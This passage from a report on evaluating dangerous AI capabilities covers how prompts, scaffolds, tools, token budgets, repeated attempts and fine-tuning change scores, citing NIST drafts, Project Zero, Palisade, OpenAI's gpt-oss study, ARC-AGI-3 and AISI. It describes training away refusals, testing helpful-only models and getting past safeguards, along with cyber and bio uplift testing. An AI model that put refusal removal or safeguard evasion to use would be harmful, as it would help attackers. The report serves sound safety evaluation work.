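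Close reading can bring large gains for little effort, though. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested several models on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. In its buffer-overflow tasks, a model has to find an input that overruns a program's memory and makes the program print a score it could not otherwise produce. Meta's prompt did not mention this goal, and the transcripts suggested that the omission was holding back the smaller models. The researchers added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it. With 20 attempts per task, the average score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 out of 1. An evaluator who saw only the 0.26 would probably have attributed it to a lack of skill.

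### Tools for hacking

For cyber tasks, NIST names a code interpreter, a debugger (which lets the user pause and inspect a running program), a decompilation tool (which turns a compiled program back into readable code), a file editor and a web browser. To choose tools, NIST suggests that evaluators can give the model whatever a human expert would use for the task, and can check transcripts for tools the model tried to call. Mentioning the tools in the opening prompt is a separate step, because a model may not use a tool it doesn't know it has.

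NIST cites Project Zero's work here. Meta's original test handed the model a program's whole source code and demanded a single answer, with no reasoning allowed. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a tool for reporting success, along with up to 16 steps per attempt. A separate checker confirmed whether each proposed attack worked. They also ran Meta's prompt with the same number of attempts, which gives a fair baseline. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest OpenAI model they tested:

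| Tests | Attempts per task | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The researchers removed an unintended easy solution from the tests in the memory-corruption rows. In both columns of those rows, they also used a program that detects crashes more reliably.

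Project Zero announced a twentyfold gain on buffer overflows, from the 0.05 that Meta had published to 1.00. At 20 attempts each, the gain is still fivefold. On memory corruption with one attempt per task, the scaffold slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score (0.26 to 0.32) and slightly lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.22 to 0.19) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.27 to 0.22). Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can string several tool calls together reliably. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that more tools are better, which supports NIST's advice to fit the scaffold to the particular model as well as to the tasks. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from letting the model reason and try again after an error.

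By NIST's reasoning, the model should have a web browser because experts use one. But many capture-the-flag tasks come from public contests, and contestants post their solutions online. NIST warns that an agent with internet access may find these during the test, which would raise its score without any gain in hacking ability. Private tasks avoid the problem. If the tasks are public, evaluators have to check the transcripts for pages that contained the answer.

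### Tools for biology and chemistry

In the chemical and biological appendix of AI 800-1, NIST suggests testing models with the tools that human experts typically use, including literature search and bioinformatics software, which analyzes genetic and protein sequences. Other examples are specialized biological or chemical AI models, interfaces to laboratory equipment, and mock versions of commercial services such as DNA synthesis companies. With a mock ordering site, evaluators can test whether a model can place an order, and no real DNA is shipped. NIST also mentions image analysis, because a model that can interpret a picture of an experimental result may be able to help someone fix a failing procedure. It considers voice interaction during laboratory work underexplored.

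The appendix cites joint pilot studies by the US and UK institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and bioinformatics packages. The appendix does not give the size of the gain.

Evaluators also learn less from giving a model tools in biology than in hacking. An agent with a debugger can complete a break-in, and the evaluator can see that it worked. In biology, an agent with sequence-analysis software can produce a design or protocol, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Tool access makes tests of the digital part more realistic, and the rest has to be assessed in studies with human participants. Different tool configurations may also give conflicting results for the same model. NIST advises evaluators in this field to try several configurations and err on the side of caution when the results conflict, which in practice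 means giving the most weight to the highest score.

### Tuning on one benchmark

NIST's evidence that elicitation can greatly raise performance includes *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study from Palisade Research, a group that investigates the offensive abilities of AI systems. The study used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had got 40 of 100 from GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet pages that no longer worked. With the benchmark's original scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 in one attempt each and 43 when it had ten attempts.

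The team then read its logs and fixed the problems it found, much as NIST would recommend a month later. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. The new one showed the full history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. Agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so the team raised the limit. It installed programs and Python packages that the model had tried to use, and made the model reply in a fixed format so that its commands would run. It also prompted the model to write out its reasoning before every action, a method called ReAct, and added a planning step that used a stronger model, o1-preview.

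The finished agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks with five attempts each, and 79 when GPT-4o also did the planning. With GPT-4o as the only model, the changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 with ten attempts each to 79 with five.

An ablation removes one element of a setup and reruns the test to see how much it contributed. NIST recommends reporting ablations for elicitation techniques, and Turtayev and colleagues ran several on their best agent:

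| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added tools | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Ten turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed reply format | 73 |
| A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, in place of GPT-4o | 71 |

The table measures what each element adds when all the others are in place, so the second and third rows don't show that tools and planning hardly matter. A model without the right program may write its own or succeed on its fourth attempt. Differences of two or three tasks may also be due to chance. The full package added far more than any single row suggests, which readers can see only because the paper also reports the plain scaffold's scores.

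The 95% score is a development score, because Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent on the same benchmark they reported and mention no held-out tasks. To check whether the answers had leaked into the models' training data, they asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within one or two turns, and the team could not rule out partial contamination. If all nine were among the 81 solved tasks, removing them would leave 72 of 76, still about 95%. However, a model may also partly remember a solution without being able to recite the flag.

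Turtayev and colleagues' lead over EnIGMA, an elaborate earlier agent, is also smaller than it looks. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100 tasks. If none of those were among the 15 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues dropped as unworkable, its rate on the remaining 85 would be about 85%. The basic finding still holds, because a rise from 43 tasks to 79 is much too large to come from selection alone, and nearly all the changes were ordinary engineering. DeepMind's low score was evidence of how it had tested Gemini as well as of what Gemini could do.

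### Fresh tasks and other people's scaffolds

Palisade's agent was tested on new tasks three months later. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025 that Palisade opened to AI agents. The first had a prize fund of $7,500 and 20 challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. Four of the seven agents that took part solved 19 challenges each.

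These four agents were developed in very different ways. One team spent about 500 hours building its scaffold. An individual entrant spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts so that the model would inspect each task before choosing a strategy and stop guessing the flag. The third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding assistant, with a prompt about the contest. Palisade's own agent from the December study solved 14 tasks.

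The 500 hours of work may still have improved the agent, because with 19 of 20 challenges solved, the first contest had almost no room left to separate good scaffolds from very good ones. In a contest of 62 challenges the following week, the agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20, Claude Code solved 5 and the December agent solved 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of these challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade had not designed its setup to do. The agents may also have run on different underlying models, which could explain part of the difference. An evaluator who had used only the first contest as a development set would have judged the two scaffolds equal. She would then have concluded from the second contest that her model was poor at hacking, when the low score was partly due to her own setup being unable to reach the targets.

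Petrov and Volkov propose bounties for outside teams that get more out of a model than its evaluators did. METR's guidelines include a similar check without prize money. At the end of an evaluation, the evaluators declare that they don't expect another team to improve much on their result, and ideally another team then tries. Bounties would need some care with models that are not yet public, but they would be a fairly cheap way to test such a declaration.

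### Whether scaffolds still matter in 2026

The capture-the-flag studies mostly concern models that are now old. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) presents a scaffold that raised the InterCode score from 39 to 73 of 100 tasks, but with models of GPT-4 Turbo's generation. Newer models arguably need less help, since they plan without a planning step and follow formats without special features. A simple prompting method had already beaten EnIGMA's specialized tools in 2024, and an off-the-shelf product matched the result of 500 hours of engineering, though only on an easy contest.

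The best evidence from 2026 that scaffolds affect scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In July, OpenAI staff reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because they were puzzled that it had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch every time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize long histories, a step the company calls compaction. With both settings on, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

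OpenAI gains from a higher score and ran this comparison itself, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, has since tested the idea on a newer model. ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

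Those are the best results from each harness, and they come from different settings of the model's reasoning effort. The full set compares like with like:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
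| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The same model can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect at these games depending on whether it may keep its own reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The stronger setup was also the cheaper one, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run against $26,000 for the 62.7% run. An evaluator who was short of money would have had no reason to choose the weaker one. (The Standard scores have one oddity, which ARC Prize leaves unexplained: low effort did half as well as none.)

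The right score to use depends on the purpose of the test, as it did with the insurance company and the criminal group. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Many reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol, so the better model also made a large difference. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for a test of dangerous capability, because an attacker who pays for the service can have retained reasoning and compaction by using the developer's recommended settings.

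These results are also evidence that scaffolds matter less than they did. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, with nothing built specifically for these games. ARC Prize also tested Astra in an outside research team's harness that let it run code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and check its predictions. When a model can do this, evaluators have less need to guess in advance which programs to install. However, the scores are too close to 100% to show what a better scaffold would add, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike real computer networks. Retained memory probably matters in a long intrusion too, since the agent has to remember what it has already tried, but how much it matters there is unknown.

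Compared with their predecessors, evaluators of 2026 models probably gain less from an ingenious scaffold and lose more by using a plain one that omits something the model normally has. This fits the suggestion in NIST's cyber appendix to observe how people apply and customize models for real cyber tasks and to use similar designs in the test. If a model is sold with a standard coding assistant, that assistant is an obvious candidate for the development set, alongside anything the evaluators have built.

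Using the developer's features makes transcript review harder. Under the Standard harness, the model's memory of earlier turns is in notes that ARC Prize can read, but under the Provider Adapter, much of it is in reasoning that OpenAI keeps private. An outside evaluator who chooses the strongest setup may therefore be unable to see why an attempt failed, and would need the developer's help to tell a real limit from a problem that a small fix would remove.

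## Fine-tuning and testing without refusals

A better scaffold does not help if the model refuses the task. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or break-ins, and many tests of dangerous capability consist of such requests. The model may still have the knowledge, but the scoring software usually scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, which included training not to refuse, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

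### How refusals distort a score

Evaluators can't simply drop the refused questions and score the rest. On a hypothetical biology test with 40 general questions and 60 specialized ones, a model that refused all the specialized questions would be scored only on the general ones.

| Way of scoring | General questions right | Specialized questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is able to answer | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 50% |
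| Refusals count as wrong | 32 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 32% |
| Refused questions dropped | 32 of 40 | None counted | 80% |

Counting refusals as wrong makes the score too low. Dropping the refused questions makes it too high here, because they were also the harder ones. If the model had refused the easier questions, dropping them would also have made the score too low.

Finding the refusals is also difficult. NAAIMES suggests searching transcripts for common refusal phrases and having another language model scan them, with people checking a sample of its results. A phrase search will catch "I can't help with that" but miss an answer that the model has left vague. The network also acknowledges that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals. Evaluators can reword their prompts, but then a low score may be due to poor rewording.

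For this reason, evaluators often ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. A developer can make one by training the model further. Careless training can damage the model's other abilities and make its scores too low again, so the helpful-only version also needs to be tested on an ordinary benchmark. Wallace and colleagues cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining the model's performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

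Some tests don't need a helpful-only version of the model. In the same study, gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, and OpenAI's closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so the team tested the ordinary o3 on those tasks. Three of the four main biology tests also produced few refusals, because their questions were about harmless laboratory work. Counting refusals on a few sample tasks is an easy way to check whether refusals are a problem, but a low count on harmless stand-in tasks doesn't predict how the model would respond to the dangerous ones.

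### What the NIST drafts say

Besides the instruction in Practice 4.1, NIST mentions fine-tuning in two appendices of AI 800-1. The cyber appendix includes it in its definition of elicitation. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST recommends judging each type of threat actor partly by its ability to fine-tune a model on private data, get around safeguards, and steal model weights.

The draft is less direct about refusals. Practice 4.2, on red teams, suggests testing a model with and without safeguards, but the aim there is to find out whether the safeguards work. Practice 4.1, on capability, doesn't mention refusals, and none of the practices mention helpful-only models. "Other means" of maximizing performance would cover using such models, but an evaluator could fine-tune a model on hacking tasks, leave its refusals in place, and believe they had followed the recommendation. Adding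 a sentence about refusals to Practice 4.1 would fix this.

NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't mention fine-tuning or refusals, and the NAAIMES guide, which builds on the AI 800-2 draft, leaves out fine-tuning. AI 800-2 itself may still cover fine-tuning, but neither text refers evaluators to it for advice on the subject.

### What each level of access allows

An outside evaluator can do only what her access to the model permits.

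| Access | Refusals | Further training | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | She can reword prompts or try to get past the safeguards | Only if the service offers fine-tuning | The model may lack the ability, or refusals may hide it |
| Helpful-only version on the developer's servers | Mostly gone | Usually none | Better evidence of inability, but training might add more |
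| The weights | She can train them away | Whatever she can afford | The best evidence, limited by her skill and budget |

An evaluator who has only the public interface can show that a model is dangerous but will struggle to show that it is safe. Trying to get past the safeguards may also break the developer's terms of service. NIST recommends that developers promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow the developer's policy on disclosing flaws. It also suggests that developers consider giving vetted researchers models with fewer safeguards. That suggestion concerns red teaming after release, when it is too late for evidence of a dangerous capability to prevent the release.

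An evaluator who tests a helpful-only version of a model still has to trust the developer that it is as capable as the model the public will get. The evaluator can check this only roughly, by running harmless tasks on both.

Only the developer of a closed model and those it trusts have the weights, so the developer does most of the fine-tuning tests itself, even though it has the strongest interest in a low score. Outsiders can also run these tests on models with open weights. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. In principle, CAISI could fine-tune such a model without asking the developer, which it could not do with a closed American one. Outsiders may still do this less well than the developer's own engineers, who have better training software and know how they built the model.

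### Why open weights call for a stricter test

A company that runs its model as an online service can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards after release, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. NIST therefore suggests that developers consider offering a model as an online service first, to learn about its effects before they publish the weights.

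The remaining safeguards are in the model itself, and users can train refusals away. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. They criticize developers who estimate the harm from an open model by how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, because attackers don't have to use that version. In its glossary, NIST similarly counts a model with dangerous capabilities as a dual-use foundation model even if users receive it with technical safeguards.

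Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to uncover. NIST lists this as an example mitigation but warns that a model may generalize from other areas of biology, and that an attacker with the weights could train it on the missing material. An evaluator of an open model should therefore test what it can do after such training, not just as released.

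### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker by fine-tuning a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own training tools. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but could not build a model of this level from scratch. They called the method malicious fine-tuning and kept the resulting weights private.

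For biology, the researchers trained the model not to refuse, to use a web browser, and to do better on a mix of biology questions and tasks. Early experiments showed the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training material for that skill. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser. They blocked websites that carried solutions, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. They didn't report the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and college-level challenges because the model had trained on them.

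The researchers compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from the closed service by evading its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

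| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

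On the last test, gpt-oss was already significantly better than the other open models before fine-tuning. The test has only 52 questions, so a score of 50% has a usual 95% interval of about 14 points either way. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average across these four, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

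Removing refusals and adding the browser produced most of the improvement in biology. Even with the extra training material, the model still did worse than the human experts at debugging protocols.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The model had no refusals to remove, and in 74% of attempts it didn't try the browser. Every model failed all the tasks in five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Three other methods, including a different style of fine-tuning, each added no more than four percentage points.

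Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, without substantially advancing the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study is more convincing on biology than on cybersecurity. The hacking attempts often failed because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Some of these resemble the failures that METR's guidelines call spurious. The researchers say their scaffolds were simple and that more elaborate ones had helped in other studies. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The small gain may mean that gpt-oss had little capability left to elicit, since it had already been trained extensively to act on its own,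 or that the attempt was too weak to elicit more.

The evidence on filtered training data is also mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's original training data. The researchers found that, once both models had anti-refusal training, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. They infer that an attacker might gain little by restoring the filtered documents, but acknowledge as a limitation that doing so might produce further gains. They didn't test this, so the "worst case" in the paper's title could be an underestimate.

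Because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals, they probably overstated how much it adds to what attackers already have. This errs on the side of caution in a study of marginal risk, the additional risk from one release, which AI 800-1 also addresses. The researchers acknowledge that small marginal increases can add up. If the danger level on a test is 60 and the best open model scores 40, five releases that each improve on the last by 4 points would reach 60, and every developer could say that its own contribution was small. A developer therefore also needs to compare the fine-tuned score with the danger level. The researchers partly did this by using o3, which was below High, as a reference point.

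### Whether fine-tuning overstates the danger

The objection that a developer's engineers can do more than a lone amateur is strongest for fine-tuning, because few people who might misuse a model have a million dollars to spend on training it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge part of this: some of their training sets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. NIST also says that basic restrictions on an online service and user verification can together manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors.

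The objection is much weaker for removing refusals than for training a model in a dangerous subject. As with scaffolds, once one skilled person has removed an open model's refusals and shared the result, an amateur can download it for free. An open model therefore needs a helpful-only test even under the weakest threat profile. Subject training takes money and specialized data, and a group that has paid for it has less reason to share the result. Testing should include it if the threat profiles include a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, and it is hard to justify leaving those groups out for an open model.

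A helpful-only test is still useful for a closed model that outsiders can't fine-tune, because attackers often find ways around refusals. The test will overstate the danger if the safeguards hold up well, but evaluators can use red-teaming results to account for that. If they measure capability only with the safeguards on, they can't tell how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

Training a model on a subject may teach it new skills instead of revealing ones it already had. This makes little difference for misuse risk, since an attacker benefits from the skill either way, but it does matter whether the attacker could afford the training and obtain the data. Evaluators can make this easier to judge by reporting the cost of the training and separate scores for the released model, the helpful-only version and the version trained on the subject.

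The results for gpt-oss also suggest that a developer with little money should remove refusals and provide a browser before attempting expensive subject training, because those two steps accounted for most of the gain in biology. This evidence comes from one model that had already been trained extensively, and subject training might add considerably more to a model that had not.

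## How many tokens and attempts a model is given

Even someone who can't fine-tune a model can pay for it to work longer or ask it to try again, and either can raise its success rate. An evaluator estimating what an attacker could achieve therefore has to decide how much computation to pay for.

One paragraph of the cyber appendix to NIST AI 800-1 covers how many tokens and attempts to give a model. NIST suggests that evaluators consider documenting or controlling costs, either to approximate what a threat actor would pay for a particular misuse or to compare a model with other models or human experts. It also lists ways more computation can help. A model can reason longer or make more tool calls, and evaluators can run separate trials and combine them by majority vote or by taking the best result. Taking the best result suits tasks where success can be verified, such as finding software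 flaws.

The AI 800-2 draft, according to The Box Commons, covers limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. These tasks need stopping conditions because an agent that has found no flaw can always keep looking. The Princeton University researchers add that the draft lists the number of trials per test item as a protocol setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Averaging more trials reduces noise without changing the expected score, but taking the best result raises the expected score, as it did for model A in the insurance example. Readers can't tell which method an evaluator used if she reports only "five trials per task".

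Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, says the draft is interested in cost control because higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. In a misuse test, though, the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker can usually raise the reasoning effort too.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

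If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success and costs 2 dollars, a first success takes 20 attempts and 40 dollars on average. But about half of attackers would succeed within 14 attempts, for 28 dollars or less, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 59 attempts and 118 dollars.

The formula holds for a single task, but evaluators usually have an average success rate over many tasks. Putting that average into the formula always gives too high a result when tasks differ in difficulty, because extra attempts help less on tasks that are already easy and don't help at all on impossible ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt (p = 0.10) of solving each task in one half of the set and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, as before. With 20 attempts per task, it solves 88% of the possible tasks, or 44% of all tasks, but the formula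 gives 64%. More attempts widen the gap, because the true figure can never pass 50% and the formula's result climbs toward 100%.

Applying the formula to each task and averaging the results would fix this if the evaluator knew each task's p, but she has to estimate p from a few attempts. With five attempts per task, a task with p = 0.10 produces no successes 59% of the time, and she will record it as impossible.

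| How the evaluator gets the success rate for 20 attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Formula applied to the 5% average | 64% |
| Formula applied to each task, with p estimated from five attempts | 20% on average |
| True rate | 44% |

The average overstates the model's ability and the task-by-task method understates it, so together they give a rough range. Only running the 20 attempts gives a direct answer. The same problem affects single tasks that matter a lot. If a model fails a task five times out of five, the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate per attempt is 45%. After 20 failures, the limit is about 14%.

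### When another attempt counts

Extra attempts matter when the attacker can recognize a success and tolerate the failures, as in the break-ins discussed earlier. In the cyber appendix, NIST gives as examples trying many inputs on a web application that may be vulnerable and debugging an attack against a copy of the target on the attacker's own machine. It contrasts these with cases that demand high accuracy on every attempt, such as attacking a closely monitored target or finding possible flaws that a human operator must then investigate.

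Monitoring can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. In the task with p = 0.05, if each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good, his chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%, even with unlimited attempts. If defenders notice half of the failures, it drops to about 10%. The plain formula would give nearly 100% in both cases. An evaluator could include monitoring in the test environment, but if she has only an ordinary success rate, she can at least do this calculation for a few plausible detection rates.

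When a person has to check each result, checking can cost far more than the tokens. Suppose each attempt uses 2 dollars of tokens and reports a flaw, and one report in 20 is real. If an expert paid 50 dollars an hour needs two hours to investigate each report, an attempt costs 102 dollars instead of 2, and the expected cost of finding the first real flaw rises from 40 dollars to 2,040. An evaluator who counts only tokens will therefore greatly underestimate the cost of the attack.

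Majority voting needs no checker, but it helps only when the model is usually right. On a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority of five attempts is correct 68% of the time. If the model is correct 40% of the time, voting lowers this to 32%. On the task with p = 0.05, voting would nearly always discard the one attempt that worked. A misuse test that combined attempts by vote would therefore hide the rare successes that an attacker with a reliable check could use.

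Feedback during an attempt can also matter. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. The model was told whether each answer was correct in one condition and got only an acknowledgement in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission added 25 points with correctness feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback made no significant difference to success on three of the five benchmarks in this comparison.

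The researchers consider such feedback most realistic where a checker exists outside the test, as with running code or formal proofs. Both conditions also gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, a set of medical questions where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one, and where a patient asking for advice couldn't have told which to keep.

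### What happened when evaluators raised the budget

The best evidence on larger budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and most of it is on hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular on the two organizations' private tasks. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The token count includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, so it grows quickly as an agent rereads much of its record at every step. AISI's scaffold used compaction to keep long runs going.

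The models AISI tested solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models from November 2025 onward gained more from large budgets than older ones, many of which leveled off early because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI concluded that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

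At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Repeated runs add up, since at $10 each, five attempts on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model. AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to estimate exact success rates, and that it can't say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

McFadyen and colleagues, who are mostly at AISI, extended the work to other subjects. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold and five runs per task in each feedback condition, and added AISI's existing data on cyber tasks. The table gives the average gains on the five benchmarks when the budget was raised from the largest that published evaluations typically use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because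 the budgets grew by different proportions.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
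| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The researchers describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small largely because the budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two accounts are consistent because they start from different budgets. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

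On the cyber tasks, the curve was still rising for all ten models that AISI had tested at up to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if it gained at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so even a slow rise counted. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack of 32 steps, three of the five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had leveled off, apparently because the task was too hard for it, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had leveled off at a high completion rate.

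HealthBench is the clearest exception, since every model's score leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This is plausible, but the benchmarks are few, and the HealthBench result could also be due to the scaffold or the language model that graded the answers. One medical benchmark is too little evidence to conclude that large token budgets are wasted on biological misuse tests.

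### One long run or ten short ones

The attempts formula treats p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as fixed, but p usually depends on how many tokens each attempt gets. An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can use them for one long run or for ten runs of 1 million, and each short run may be much less likely to succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalyzing their runs. They divided the full budget for each task among one, two, five or ten independent runs and counted the task as solved if any of them succeeded. On average across models, ten short runs solved more tasks than one long run on all five benchmarks. The advantage was large on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and small on TerminalBench (72% against 66%) and FrontierMath (65% against 63%).

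Below the full budget, one long run often beat ten short ones. On TerminalBench, ten runs did better only when the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens, because with less than that, a tenth of the budget wasn't enough to finish the work. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator of a current model should therefore lengthen the runs until the gains slow down, only then use the remaining budget for repeats, and choose the split on the development set.

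### What a test stopped on a rising curve can tell

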